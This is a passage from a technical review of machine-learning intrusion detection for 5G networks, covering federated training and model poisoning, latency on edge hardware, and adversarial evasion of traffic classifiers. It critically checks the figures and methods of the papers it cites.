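- **SCAFFOLD** estimates how each site's training direction differs from the average direction and corrects every step for the difference.
- **FedNova** divides each site's change by the number of steps it took, so that a busy site does not dominate.
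- **FedPer** averages only the early layers of the network. Each site keeps its own final layers.

### Attacks recorded at only one site

In *Federated Learning for 5G and Beyond, a Blessing and a Curse*, Djaidja, Brik and colleagues compared FedAvg, FedProx, SCAFFOLD and FedPer across eight network slices. They created the slices by dividing the training part of NSL-KDD into eight portions, so the data came from 1998 traffic rather than a 5G network.

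When the data were divided evenly and at random, every method reached about 80 per cent accuracy on separate test data. Models that each slice trained alone also reached about 80 per cent, so sharing brought no benefit.

The team then gave every slice normal traffic but put some types of attack in only one slice. Two slices had only normal traffic and Neptune, a flood of connection requests that is by far the most common attack in the dataset. The table compares a model trained on all the data in one place with the three methods that produce a single shared model. The percentages come from the paper's counts for 9,711 harmless flows and 8,139 attack flows.

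| Training | Harmless flows labelled correctly | Neptune flows named correctly | All attack flows named correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg | 99.3% | 31% | 25% |
| FedProx | 99.3% | 32% | 24% |
| SCAFFOLD | 99.1% | 31% | 26% |
| All data in one place | 94.7% | 98% | 79% |

The shared models failed almost completely on some attacks that the centrally trained model recognised well. Of 665 flows from the Smurf attack, for instance, the centrally trained model identified 656, the SCAFFOLD model identified 8, and the other two shared models identified none. The shared models also missed more than two thirds of the Neptune attack by Djaidja and colleagues' own counts, although they write that the models learned it well.

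They recommend SCAFFOLD, whose training loss was steadier and lower, at about 1 compared with about 2 for FedAvg and FedProx. Its advantage on the test data was small. It identified 122 more attack flows than FedAvg, while central training identified about 4,400 more. FedPer had the lowest training loss of the four, below 0.5, but its models did no better on the test data than those trained alone. The private layers had adapted to local traffic, and knowledge of the attacks had not spread between slices.

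The centrally trained model also raised more false alarms, mislabelling 5.3 per cent of harmless flows, compared with 0.7 per cent for FedAvg. Part of its higher recall may therefore come from flagging traffic more readily. Comparing the models at the same false-positive rate would show how much.

Sharing lowered accuracy for some slices. The two slices with Neptune reached about 70 per cent accuracy when trained alone, but only 65 or 66 per cent with the shared models, as calculated from the counts. This division of attacks between slices was extreme, since a common flood would probably reach many sites on a real network. But a rare attack might well appear at only one site, and an operator would most want the sites to learn from each other in that case.

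### Two simulated 5G cores

In *DDoS attack detection using unsupervised federated learning for 5G networks and beyond* (2023), Sheikhi and Kostakos used a setup closer to a mobile network. They built two virtual 5G cores from open-source software, each with three simulated base stations and three attackers. One core received a SYN flood and the other a UDP flood. Each core trained an autoencoder on its own packets, and a cloud server combined the two models by federated averaging.

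After three rounds, the F1 was 0.9988 at one core and 0.9990 at the other, on test data that included both floods. The two researchers give no scores for an autoencoder trained at one core alone, so it is unclear how much sharing helped. Because an autoencoder can flag unfamiliar attacks, each core might have done almost as well without the other.

The inputs may also have made the task too easy. They included the time since the start of the recording, the connection number assigned by the analysis software, and the packet's tunnel identifier. With only three attackers per core, the tunnel identifier could reveal which packets came from an attacker.

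Sheikhi and Kostakos used their own simulated traffic in this experiment, with 14,932 harmless packets and 10,000 from each flood, although *Supervised Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection for 5G Networks* lists the experiment among those that used 5G-NIDD. That later paper's own data, which it also calls 5G-NIDD, contain 14,932 harmless records and 10,000 malicious ones, so they probably come from the same simulation.

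### Three datasets of connected devices

In *Dataset-centric evaluation of federated intrusion detection models in IoT networks*, Bilal, Ul Islam and colleagues (2026) used Edge-IIoTset, CICIoT2023 and TII-SSRC-23 (8.7 million flows from an emulated network). They first split each dataset into simulated sites, then ran a test in which each whole dataset acted as one site. The scores below are a transformer's macro-F1 in per cent, which weights every class of traffic equally.

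| Data | Sites | How the team divided the data | FedAvg | FedProx | FedNova |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edge-IIoTset | 6 | By device or application | 95.0 | 95.7 | 96.5 |
| CICIoT2023 | 10 | By groups of devices | 93.2 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| TII-SSRC-23 | 5 | At random | 90.0 | 91.7 | 93.0 |
| All three | 3 | One dataset per site | 89.9 | 90.9 | 91.7 |

FedNova has the best score in every row, but its correction for unequal work cannot easily explain this. The largest gain is on TII-SSRC-23, where the sites had similar random samples and made the same number of passes. Bilal and colleagues write that FedNova and FedAvg should coincide when all sites do equal work. The gaps of one to three points may therefore reflect chance or differences in the effective step size.

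This study is also the source of the loss of up to 30 points of macro-F1 mentioned earlier, for models trained on one dataset and tested on another. The team gives the figure without a table, so it is unclear which datasets or algorithms it refers to. Hakim and colleagues describe the models as non-federated, but according to the original study they were trained by federated learning across the sites of a single dataset. Federated training therefore did not prevent the usual loss on a new network, presumably because all the sites came from the same network.

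Training on all three datasets together raised macro-F1 to about 90 per cent on each. This is useful for an operator who can include every network in the training, but it does not show that the detector would work on a network left out of it. The combined test also used only four broad classes: harmless traffic, floods, scans and password guessing.

This last experiment is the most realistic federated test so far, because the three "sites" had different devices and came from different laboratories. The reported training speeds are inconsistent. According to a table, FedNova reached 95 per cent accuracy in 40 rounds and FedAvg in 50, but according to the text, FedNova took 20 rounds and FedAvg 30 to 35. Neither model reached 95 per cent on the test data, with final accuracies of 94.2 per cent for FedNova and 92.7 per cent for FedAvg.

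### How a dishonest site can shift the average

An intruder who takes over one site can poison the shared detector, for instance by labelling attacks as harmless in the training data or changing the parameters before the site returns them.

If a site has a share p of the total weight and shifts a parameter by δ, the average moves by pδ. One of 20 equal sites therefore moves the average by only δ/20, but plain averaging does not limit δ, so a large enough change can outweigh all the honest sites together. The site also reports its own data size, so it could claim more weight than its data justifies.

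*SecureDyn-FL* (Soomro, Ur Rehman and colleagues, 2026) tested shared training on N-BaIoT, a dataset of traffic from nine connected devices infected with botnet software. A reduced version of the dataset was divided among 20 simulated sites. In one scenario, half of the sites had only harmless traffic and the other half had only attacks. When dishonest sites scaled up their updates, the accuracy of plain averaging fell to 47.06 per cent. This matches the share of attacks in the reduced dataset (80,000 of 170,000 samples), so the poisoned detector was evidently classifying every sample as an attack.

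A less noticeable attack can damage recall on one class and leave the overall score fairly high. In *WeiDetect*, Sameera, Vinod and colleagues (2025) simulated 20 sites, three of which deliberately altered some of their training samples from one chosen class. On CIC-Darknet2020, recall on that class fell from 76.1 to 3.6 per cent, while the overall F1 fell from 89.8 to 76.0 per cent. However, the classes in this dataset are types of Tor and VPN traffic, not attacks, and the team's version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 contains eight attack types but no harmless traffic. The results therefore show how poisoning makes a model confuse types of traffic, but they do not measure how many attacks it would let through as harmless.

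In *BRFID*, Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026) found that flipping labels at one site had almost no effect on the shared detector. Three simulated sites each trained 100 decision trees on part of CIC-IDS2017, and the detector took a majority vote of all 300 trees instead of averaging parameters. One site flipped up to 60 per cent of its labels, but the detector's accuracy stayed above 99.9 per cent because the 200 trees trained on unaltered labels outvoted the other 100.

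The score of the dishonest site's own model fell from 99.96 to 84.33 per cent, and Muallem and colleagues suggest that a server could use such a drop to identify the site. Even 84 per cent is surprisingly high, since a model trained on mostly wrong labels should usually give the wrong answer. The experiment was also a single run and needs repeating before anyone relies on this signal.

### Median and trimmed averages

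A server can limit the influence of extreme updates by changing how it combines them. The simplest rules treat each parameter separately. The median takes the middle value, while a trimmed mean discards the k highest and k lowest values and averages the rest. Krum, another common rule, selects the one complete update closest to its neighbours.

If five sites return 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 5.00 for a parameter, the mean is 1.09, but the median and the trimmed mean with k = 1 are both 0.12. *KeTS* (2025) explains that k should be at least the number of dishonest sites, so trimming can work only if dishonest sites are a minority.

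The same rules can discard what an honest site has learned. Suppose only one of five sites has experienced a signalling storm, and training there raises a parameter from 0 to 1 while the others leave it at 0. The mean is 0.2, but the median and the trimmed mean are both 0. The server cannot distinguish a site that has experienced an unusual attack from one sending false updates using these values alone.

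Results from Sameera and colleagues suggest that this drawback can outweigh the benefit. They distributed the data unevenly among the sites. The table gives the F1 scores in per cent when dishonest sites altered 10 per cent of their samples from one class.

| Rule | CIC-Darknet2020 | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain averaging, no attack | 89.8 | 94.2 |
| Plain averaging | 76.0 | 91.8 |
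| Median | 74.8 | 87.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 77.5 | 88.8 |
| Krum | 75.5 | 92.7 |
| WeiDetect | 87.0 | 93.3 |

The median did worse than no defence on both datasets, and the trimmed mean did worse on one. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the median's score barely changed when the share of altered samples rose from 10 to 50 per cent, so much of its shortfall probably came from ignoring honest sites. Testing the median without attackers would show whether this is right, but the team reports an attack-free score only for plain averaging.

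WeiDetect, the team's own defence, tests each site's model on labelled data held by the server. It fits a statistical curve, the Weibull distribution, to the resulting F1 scores and keeps a fixed number of sites that rank highest on the curve. Because the curve always rises with the score, keeping the sites with the highest F1 would give the same selection. The benefit must come from the server's test data, which an operator would have to collect, label and keep up to date. An honest site with unusual traffic could still score badly and be excluded.

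These rules are also poorly suited to a small number of sites. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) points out that with four sites, the median is identical to a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end, because both average only the middle two values for each parameter. Krum's formal guarantee requires at least 2f + 3 sites to tolerate f dishonest ones, so four sites are too few to tolerate even one dishonest site.

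More elaborate defences examine how updates change over time. Soomro and colleagues propose one that rejects updates that look unusual compared with earlier rounds and lets each site adapt its own classifier. Its accuracy was 98.23 per cent under the attack that reduced plain averaging to 47.06 per cent. It was more accurate under another attack (99.01 per cent) than with no attack (98.40 per cent), so small differences between these scores mean little.

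In a separate test with evenly mixed data and half of the sites dishonest, accuracy was 99.1 per cent with this defence and 52 per cent without it. The team assumed that dishonest sites do not cooperate or adapt to the defence. If half of the sites coordinated to send the same plausible update, the server could not identify the honest half from the updates alone. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that modern attacks already create updates that look statistically normal but bias the average.

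Inspecting updates can also undermine the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide, because a server that reads a site's raw updates may be able to reconstruct some of its traffic features. Encrypting the updates can prevent this, but it also blocks many of the checks that detect poisoning. Soomro and colleagues try to keep both protections by using a form of encryption that allows calculations on encrypted numbers, which requires extra computation at every site.

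## Measurements of speed, size and energy on edge hardware

Shared training adds to the work of an edge server, which already runs the detector alongside other programs. Researchers have timed several detectors on servers and small boards, but most timed only the neural network's calculation (inference), which can be a tiny part of the delay between the start of an attack and the response.

### Delays by location

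In their June 2026 review, Hussain and colleagues give these detection delays:

| Location | Delay | Computing capacity | Traffic covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The device itself | Under 1 ms | Very limited | One device |
| Edge server | 1–10 ms | Moderate | A cell or site |
| Cloud | 80–120 ms | Abundant | The whole network |

Measured detection delays are compared with a limit of 1 to 10 milliseconds for the most urgent network slices, such as those for vehicles and remote surgery. Ordinary broadband slices can tolerate 10 to 100 milliseconds, and slices for electricity meters can tolerate seconds.

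The review cites two general surveys of edge computing for its cloud figure of 80 to 120 milliseconds, *Edge Intelligence* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) and *Convergence of Edge Computing and Deep Learning* (Wang and Han, 2019). Neither is a timing experiment on attack detectors. Hussain and colleagues do not state the distance, network load or machine behind the figure. They also use it for both the round trip to the cloud and the total detection delay there, which leaves no time for the detector to run. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a data centre 1,000 kilometres away adds only about 10 milliseconds for the round trip. Detection at a regional data centre could therefore be much faster than the figure in the table.

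The figure of under 10 milliseconds for inference at the edge has less experimental support than the review implies. Hussain and colleagues cite LUCID, a small DDoS detector from 2020, as evidence for it. But Doriguzzi-Corin and colleagues measured LUCID's throughput rather than the time it took per sample. Their small board processed about 23,000 samples per second in batches of 1,024, or about 45 milliseconds per batch. Smaller batches would finish sooner, but the team did not report how long they took. The review gives no source for its figure of under 1 millisecond on the device.

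### Measured speeds and sizes

Three other papers report measurements from very different machines. The four models in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* take up 4.7 to 7.9 kilobytes each. In *Quantum-Enhanced Learning Framework for Intelligent and AI-Native 6G Wireless Networks*, Dastagir, Saini and colleagues (2026) ran a compact transformer on a Raspberry Pi 4. In *AI-Driven Self-Protection in 6G Networks*, Tsiakalos and Tsiakalos (2025) timed a combination of decision trees, an autoencoder and a deep network on an edge server.

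| Detector | Machine | Load | Inference speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LUCID, 2,241 parameters | Jetson TX2 board with GPU | Batches of 1,024 | 23,000 samples/s |
| LUCID | Xeon server | Test data from disk | 55,000 samples/s |
| LSTM, about a million parameters | Xeon server | Test data from disk | 1,300 samples/s |
| Tiny feed-forward network, 4.7 KB | Not named | One sample at a time | 0.11 ms |
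| Tiny decision tree, 5.7 KB | Not named | One sample at a time | 0.16 ms |
| Tiny convolutional network, 4.8 KB | Not named | One sample at a time | 0.21 ms |
| Tiny LSTM, 7.9 KB | Not named | One sample at a time | 0.40 ms |
| Transformer, 105,860 parameters | GPU | Not stated | 0.0086 ms |
| The same transformer, 8-bit version | Raspberry Pi 4 | Not stated | 16.84 ms |
| Three models combined | 16-core server with GPU | Up to 12,000 flows/s | 2.2 ms (median) |

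These times reflect the machine and the timing method as much as the model. The transformer has about 250 times as many parameters as the tiny feed-forward network, yet its GPU time is about a thirteenth as long. The tiny network needs only about 400 multiplications, which take a modern processor less than a microsecond, so most of its 0.11 milliseconds is presumably software overhead. The transformer's GPU time is probably an average over a large batch. The same transformer took about 2,000 times as long on the Raspberry Pi as on the GPU. At that speed, the Pi could process about 59 inputs per second one at a time, while the industrial gateway described earlier handled 340 flows per second.

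For LUCID, memory was a tighter limit than speed. Each sample takes up 8,800 bytes, so collecting 23,000 samples per second for the full 100-second window would need about 20 gigabytes of memory, and the board had eight. Doriguzzi-Corin and colleagues found that reducing the window to 10 seconds and the sample to 10 packets cut the memory needed by a factor of 100, while F1 fell only from 99.46 to 99.28 per cent.

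Retraining LUCID on the board took about 75 minutes with the GPU and two hours without it. The larger LSTM would have needed more than 25 hours. An operator might accept a delay of an hour or two after a new attack appears, but a day is a long time to rely on the old detector.

Few studies report energy measurements. Dastagir and colleagues call their model energy-efficient and report its size, speed and number of calculations, but not its energy use. Tsiakalos and Tsiakalos list energy among their measures but give no figure for it in their results. Hussain and colleagues cite an experiment by Franco-Valiente and colleagues in which an Apple M4 Pro processor analysed call records from Milan about 35 per cent faster than a 36-core server and used about 96 per cent less energy. That experiment processed a large batch of stored records, so it does not show how much energy a rapid decision on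 live traffic uses.

Energy per decision is power divided by throughput. A board that draws 4 watts uses 68 millijoules per decision at 59 decisions per second, but only 0.17 millijoules at 23,000. Batching can therefore save energy by raising throughput, but each sample has to wait for the rest of its batch.

### Pruning and quantisation

Quantisation stores a network's parameters with fewer bits. In a common 8-bit method, the software divides each weight w by a step size s and rounds the result to a whole number:

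q = round(w/s), with s = max|w|/127

If the largest weight is 0.635, the step is 0.005. A weight of 0.1234 becomes 25, which stands for 0.125. The rounding error never exceeds half a step, and each weight takes up one byte instead of four.

Pruning removes parameters that contribute little. Removing individual weights leaves scattered zeros, which rarely speed up ordinary hardware, so structured pruning removes whole filters or units. Removing half of LUCID's 64 filters, for example, would halve its convolution work. A third method, distillation, trains a small network to reproduce the outputs of a large one.

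Hussain and colleagues estimate that these compression methods typically remove 70 to 90 per cent of the extra delay of a deeper model and lower accuracy by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. If a simple model took 2 milliseconds and a deep one took 10, compression would cut the deep model's time to between 2.8 and 4.4 milliseconds. They cite no experiment for this range.

Dastagir and colleagues found that their transformer's accuracy fell from 85.18 per cent to 84.76 per cent in the 8-bit version on the Raspberry Pi. Storing each parameter in one byte should have reduced the parameters' total size from about 0.42 to 0.11 megabytes, but the model file grew from 0.55 to 0.65 megabytes. The conversion probably left many parameters in their original form or added other data. The team did not time the original version on the Pi, so the effect on speed there is unknown.

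Accuracy fell far more at an earlier step, from 93.31 to 85.18 per cent. The team had trained the model with a small quantum circuit, then removed the circuit so that the detector could run on ordinary hardware. The version that scored 93.31 per cent never ran on the Pi.

### From inference time to detection time

A detector that relies on complete flow records has to wait for them, and even LUCID, which does not, collects packets until its time window closes. The full delay is

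T = T_observe + T_features + T_infer + T_respond

Suppose an operator runs the fastest tiny model with a one-second window, the shortest that Doriguzzi-Corin and colleagues tried. Suppose also that feature extraction and response take the median times that Tsiakalos and Tsiakalos measured, and that the flood begins just as the window opens.

| Stage | Time |
| --- | --- |
| Observation | 1,000 ms |
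| Feature extraction | 1.4 ms |
| Inference | 0.11 ms |
| Decision and response | 2.0 ms |
| Total | About 1,003.5 ms |

The total is 100 times the 10-millisecond budget, and the model's share of that total is only 0.11 milliseconds. With the 100-second window used in LUCID's main tests, the delay would exceed 100 seconds. If an attack begins at a random moment, the wait for the window to end averages half the window's length, which is still far longer than the budget allows.

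A detector could instead decide after a fixed number of packets. LUCID's F1 rose as samples grew to five packets and changed little after that. The hijacked camera in the first section sends 600 packets per second, so its fifth packet arrives 6.7 milliseconds after its first. Adding 3.5 milliseconds for the other stages brings the total to 10.2 milliseconds, just over the budget. A device that sends ten packets per second would need 400 milliseconds to supply five packets. The tiny models could in principle decide from a single packet, because their inputs come from its header, but those few inputs transferred poorly to other networks.

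Tsiakalos and Tsiakalos report a median of 5.6 milliseconds from detection to action, and a 95th percentile of 9.8 milliseconds. They measure from when the data reach the feature-extraction software. They use a sliding window of length 64 but don't give its unit, so any time spent filling it is unknown. Even without that time, the median exceeds their 5-millisecond limit for remote surgery and autonomous driving.

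### Time to respond

Estimates of response time vary even more than estimates of inference time. Tsiakalos and Tsiakalos measured a median of 1.3 milliseconds to install a rule through local network software. Hussain and colleagues give about 50 milliseconds for a similar change in one example and about a second elsewhere. They allow 10 to 100 milliseconds for a program on an O-RAN controller and tens of seconds to start a new virtual traffic filter. Blocking radio capacity inside the base station takes about a millisecond but affects only one cell.

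In their review, Hussain and colleagues give the example of a slice for collision warnings with a 3-millisecond budget. They allow 0.4 milliseconds to collect measurements, 0.6 to detect the attack, 0.1 to pass on the alert and 1.2 to respond through the O-RAN controller. The total is 2.3 milliseconds, but these values are assumed, not measured on one working system. The review's own range for that controller starts at 10 milliseconds, which would raise the total to at least 11.1. The example also leaves out the observation window of its detector, which is similar to LUCID.

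The review's main claim that 6G security can meet a 1-millisecond limit has a similar basis. Hussain and colleagues reach exactly 1 millisecond by adding 0.1 milliseconds for verifying a signature, 0.3 for looking up an access policy, 0.5 for inference, 0.05 for transport and 0.05 for variation in timing. They name a type of processor only for the signature check.

Detection on radio controllers has taken longer in tests. Hussain and colleagues cite an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues on a small test network, where a controller program detected a signalling storm in 90 milliseconds and used 1.2 per cent of the processor. The attacker was sending 132 connection requests per second, so about 12 had arrived by then, and the operator still had 60 milliseconds to act before the base station became overloaded. In another cited test, by Moore and colleagues, an autoencoder on an O-RAN controller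 detected and responded to an attack in under a second. Hussain and colleagues also discuss detectors on programmable switches, which could drop packets without waiting for a controller, but give no timings for them.

The signalling storm suggests that a detector's deadline is sometimes the time an attack takes to cause harm, rather than the slice's message budget. This applies to a detector that examines copies of packets, because it does not delay the originals. The storm took about 150 milliseconds to cause harm. A flood that delays collision warnings from the start leaves much less time.

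### The slowest one per cent

For safety-critical slices, Hussain and colleagues require the 99th percentile of the delay, the value that 99 per cent of responses do not exceed, to fit the budget. For less urgent slices they accept the 95th percentile. If 98 responses take 5 milliseconds each and two take 100, the average is 6.9 milliseconds, within a 10-millisecond budget, but the 99th percentile is 100 milliseconds.

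Their method adds the 99th percentiles of the separate stages. They say that the sum can never be lower than the 99th percentile of the whole process, so a slice that passes this test is safe. That is not true in general. Imagine three independent stages that each take 1 millisecond in 99.1 per cent of cases and 10 milliseconds in the rest. Each has a 99th percentile of 1 millisecond, for a sum of 3. But the chance that at least one stage is slow is

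1 − 0.991³ ≈ 2.7 per cent

The 99th percentile of the total is therefore 12 milliseconds. For three stages, adding their 99.67th percentiles would give a safe upper bound on the total's 99th percentile, because the chance that any stage exceeds its limit is then at most 1 per cent. Timing the whole process directly would be better.

Tsiakalos and Tsiakalos say that they measured the whole process, but the minimum, median and 95th percentile they report for it each equal the sum of the values for the four stages. Such figures rarely add up exactly, so the totals were probably calculated by adding the stage values. They also report no 99th percentile. Hakim and colleagues recorded the 99th percentile over 1,000 calls to each tiny model, but they report only averages in their efficiency results.

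### Load, shared processors and packet loss

Doriguzzi-Corin and colleagues loaded their test data from disk and left measuring the speed of live packet processing for later work. They estimated that the board could handle 1.9 million packets per second without its GPU, assuming 100 packets in every sample. At the test data's average of 27 packets per sample, the rate would be about 500,000. If an attacker forges a new source address for every packet, each packet becomes a separate flow and the limit falls to about 19,000 packets per second. By comparison, a one-gigabit link can carry about 1.5 million of the smallest packets per second.

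Delays also grow sharply as a detector approaches its limit. In a simple queueing model with random arrivals and processing times, a detector that can handle μ records per second and receives λ takes an average of 1/(μ − λ) seconds per record, including the wait. The 99th percentile is about 4.6 times the average. For a detector that needs 0.1 milliseconds per record, μ is 10,000:

| Records per second | Average delay | 99th percentile |
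| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 0.2 ms | 0.9 ms |
| 9,000 | 1 ms | 4.6 ms |
| 9,900 | 10 ms | 46 ms |

Above 10,000 records per second, the queue grows until the server discards some records. A flood attack can exceed this rate, so the server may discard records during the very attack the detector is meant to catch.

Tsiakalos and Tsiakalos came closer to live conditions in a two-hour trial on traffic copied from a 5G test network, which averaged 8,500 flows per second. The 95th-percentile latency was 10.4 milliseconds, although they give it as below 10 in their abstract. They sent the responses to a sandbox, so no real traffic was blocked. The false-positive rate was 3.9 per cent, or about 330 false alarms per second if nearly all the flows were harmless.

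For the stage timings, they fixed the processor's clock speed and the batch size, which makes the results easier to repeat but removes some of the variation that occurs on a server shared with other programs. Their detector used 11.2 gigabytes of memory in the trial, about a third of the total on the smallest edge server in Hussain and colleagues' typical range.

An overloaded monitoring port can also drop packets before they reach the detector. If it dropped 10 per cent at random, only 59 per cent of five-packet sequences would arrive complete. For the rest, the detector would have to wait for more packets or decide from incomplete data, and a test that reads every packet from a disk measures neither effect.

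## Evasion experiments on traffic records

Almost all the attackers in the experiments so far ran a standard tool and did nothing to avoid detection. A real attacker who suspects that a neural network is monitoring traffic might pad packets, slow down or add pauses until the alarms stop. Researchers usually study such evasion by taking a stored record of an attack flow from a public dataset, altering its features with a program, and checking whether the detector still flags it. These experiments are easy to run because they require no live traffic, but the altered record may describe traffic that could not exist.

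### How a small change flips the verdict

Let s(x) be the detector's score for a record x, and let τ be the threshold above which it raises an alarm. The attacker looks for the smallest change d that brings the score below the threshold:

minimise ‖d‖ subject to s(x + d) < τ

Here ‖d‖ is the size of the change. Many experiments define it as the largest change to any single feature and cap it at a budget ε.

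An attacker who knows the detector can calculate the gradient ∇s(x), which gives the rate at which the score rises with each feature. The simplest method then moves every feature by ε in the direction that lowers the score:

d = −ε · sign(∇s(x))

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which comes from research on image recognition.

A hypothetical detector uses three scaled features: packets per second (x₁), mean packet size (x₂) and the rate of replies from the server (x₃). Its score is s(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ − 3x₃, and it raises an alarm when the score is above zero. A flood with x = (0.8, 0.3, 0.1) scores 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 1.0. The gradient of a linear score is its list of weights, here (2, −1, −3), so the attacker reduces the score by lowering the first feature and raising the other two. Changing each feature by ε = 0.2 gives the record (0.6, 0.5, 0.3), which scores 1.2 − 0.5 − 0.9 =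 −0.2, and the detector labels it harmless.

The score can fall by at most ε(2 + 1 + 3) = 6ε, so any budget ε above one sixth is enough. With dozens of features, many small weights add up in the same way, so a minor change to each feature can change the score substantially.

A neural network's gradient changes from point to point, so a stronger method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. If a step exceeds the budget, PGD moves the record back within it. Neither method works directly on a decision tree, whose score stays constant until a feature crosses a split point.

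### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the detector's design and parameters, as an intruder who had taken over the edge server might.

Other attackers can only query the detector. They submit a record, observe the verdict or score, and adjust the record. Hakim and colleagues tested their tiny models against this kind of attack using 100 samples. On a live network, each query would be malicious traffic that might raise an alarm. A detector also normally reports to the operator, not the sender, so the attacker might have to infer the verdict from whether the traffic gets through.

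In the third approach, called transfer, the attacker trains a substitute detector on similar data and runs a white-box attack on it, hoping that the altered records also fool the real detector. This needs no queries, but it works only if the two detectors make similar mistakes. Papers use "black-box" for both query and transfer attacks, and some call transfer "gray-box", so readers can't tell from the label alone what the attacker could do.

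### Why traffic differs from images

An attacker can change any pixel of a photograph independently and still have an image, but flow features depend on each other. The hijacked camera in the first section sent 900 packets and 54,000 bytes in 1.5 seconds, so its mean packet size was 60 bytes. If a program raises the mean to 90 bytes and leaves the other numbers alone, no set of packets can produce the record. The attacker could pad every packet to 90 bytes, but the total would then rise to 81,000 bytes and the rate from 36,000 to 54,000 bytes per second, and either change might make the flow look more suspicious.

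The sender also cannot set every feature. In the three-feature example, the replies come from the server under attack. If x₃ is fixed, the score can fall by only 3ε. A budget of 0.2 then leaves the score at 0.4, still above the threshold, and the attacker needs a budget of more than one third instead of one sixth.

A valid record may also no longer describe an effective attack. A flood sent at a tenth of its original packet rate will probably evade the detector, but the server may then handle it easily.

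### Two early answers from one laboratory

*Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues, 2020) was the first large test of whether these limits protect a detector. The team, at Pennsylvania State University, attacked small feed-forward networks trained on NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15. They used the data to derive rules for which services and flags can occur with each protocol, and allowed only changes that obeyed those rules. With full knowledge of the network, they made it classify more than 95 per cent of the records they tried as harmless. In one run on NSL-KDD, they changed an average of about four of each record's 123 inputs.

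They also built a fixed set of changes that an attacker could apply to any record without further calculation. On NSL-KDD, changing only three features this way sometimes made the network misclassify more than 80 per cent of the test records.

To measure transfer, Sheatsley and colleagues trained five networks on separate fifths of the training data, along with four simpler kinds of model, and counted how many of the records that fooled one model also fooled another. The highest rates were 93 per cent for changes tailored to each record and 100 per cent for the fixed set of changes. Between networks of the same kind, the averages were 73 and 97 per cent respectively. In a further test on NSL-KDD, an attacker limited to altering five randomly chosen features out of 41 still succeeded almost half the time. They concluded that the constraints did not make these detectors robust.

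The detectors were weak even before the attack, with accuracies of 77 and 75 per cent. In the NSL-KDD run just mentioned, the network labelled 2,532 of the 6,416 attack records in the unaltered test data as harmless. Nearly all the training records for IRC, an old chat system, were harmless, and the attack exploited this peculiarity of the dataset by often changing a record's service to IRC. The protocol rules permit this change, but an attack on a web server cannot become IRC traffic and still reach the web server.

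A year later, *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021), from the same laboratory, reached the opposite conclusion. The team reduced NSL-KDD to 11 features and used an algorithm to learn which combinations of values never occur. They assumed a white-box attacker and also tested the method on a dataset of phishing websites. Up to 82 per cent of the records altered by PGD broke the learned rules. They then tried to repair the invalid records by changing up to a fifth of their features. On the phishing data, this restored 34 per cent of the model's accuracy.

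The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions, because their attacks differed. PGD changes every feature a little, which breaks many rules at once, whereas the 2020 attack changed a few features and checked the rules as it went. When the 2021 team designed an attack that changed one feature at a time, they could repair nearly all of its records. The constraints therefore mainly stopped PGD, which ignored them. The scoring also favoured the defender, because the 2021 team counted every record they failed to repair as a correct detection, although a better repair method might have succeeded. The learned rules were also imperfect, since 1.7 per cent of the genuine NSL-KDD test records broke them.

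### How many altered records are valid

Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, also tested whether altered records were valid, using seven well-known attack algorithms. They generated the records from the malicious part of NSL-KDD, with full knowledge of a feed-forward network, rather than collecting them from earlier papers. They then filtered out records that broke the rules, which made up 80.3 per cent of the worst algorithm's output. For most of the attacks, counting only valid records reduced severity, their measure of damage to the detector, by 52 to 99.8 per cent.

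The filter checks that a record has exactly one protocol, that its service and flag suit that protocol, and that yes-or-no features are 0 or 1. It does not check arithmetic, such as whether the byte and packet counts are compatible, so some of the records it accepts as valid may also be impossible. It may also wrongly reject records. According to the text, the filter rounds yes-or-no values to the nearest whole number, but the pseudocode converts them to integers, which in many programming languages drops the fraction. A TCP indicator of 0.97 would then become 0 instead of 1, and the filter would reject the record.

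Grini and colleagues also generated records against more complex networks. Four of the algorithms produced no valid records against a convolutional network, and the team suggests that complex models are more robust. A low share of valid records is weak evidence for this, because the algorithms did not enforce the rules that valid records must follow. An attacker who builds those rules into the search could do much better, as the 2020 experiments had already shown.

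The most direct test of this point is *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, November 2026). Zaro trained four detectors on the corrected version of CIC-IDS2017 and let the attacker change 42 of the 82 features, mainly the sizes, counts and timing of the attacker's own packets and the totals that depend on them. The attacker could not change TCP flags or the server's replies. Zaro then checked eight arithmetic identities, such as bytes per second equalling total bytes divided by duration. All the original flows satisfied them, but 74 to 93 per cent of the altered flows broke at least one, depending on the attack and budget.

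Zaro repeated the attacks with the dependent features recalculated after every step, so that all eight identities held. This barely weakened the attacks. With the largest budget, a convolutional network's detection rate was 18.7 per cent without recalculation and 20.7 per cent with it. For a transformer, the rates were 66.7 and 65.6 per cent. The share of invalid records is therefore a poor measure of how safe a detector is, because an attacker may be able to correct the arithmetic with almost no loss of effectiveness. Even the corrected records might not correspond to any possible sequence of packets, since eight identities do not capture everything that a protocol requires.

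Several other papers from 2026 acknowledge this limit. Nassiri et al. (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, treat successful evasion on altered flow records as a weakness of the model, not as proof that the traffic could exist. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) describes a gradient-free attack that moves each attack flow part of the way towards the average harmless flow. The attack's constraints rule out negative byte counts and fractional packets but do not guarantee realistic traffic. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) argues that changes of up to 0.1 on the normalised scale are modest enough for an attacker to make. But small changes can make flows just as inconsistent as large ones can. At Zaro's smallest budget, at least 74 per cent of the altered flows broke an identity.

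### One set of detectors, three kinds of attacker

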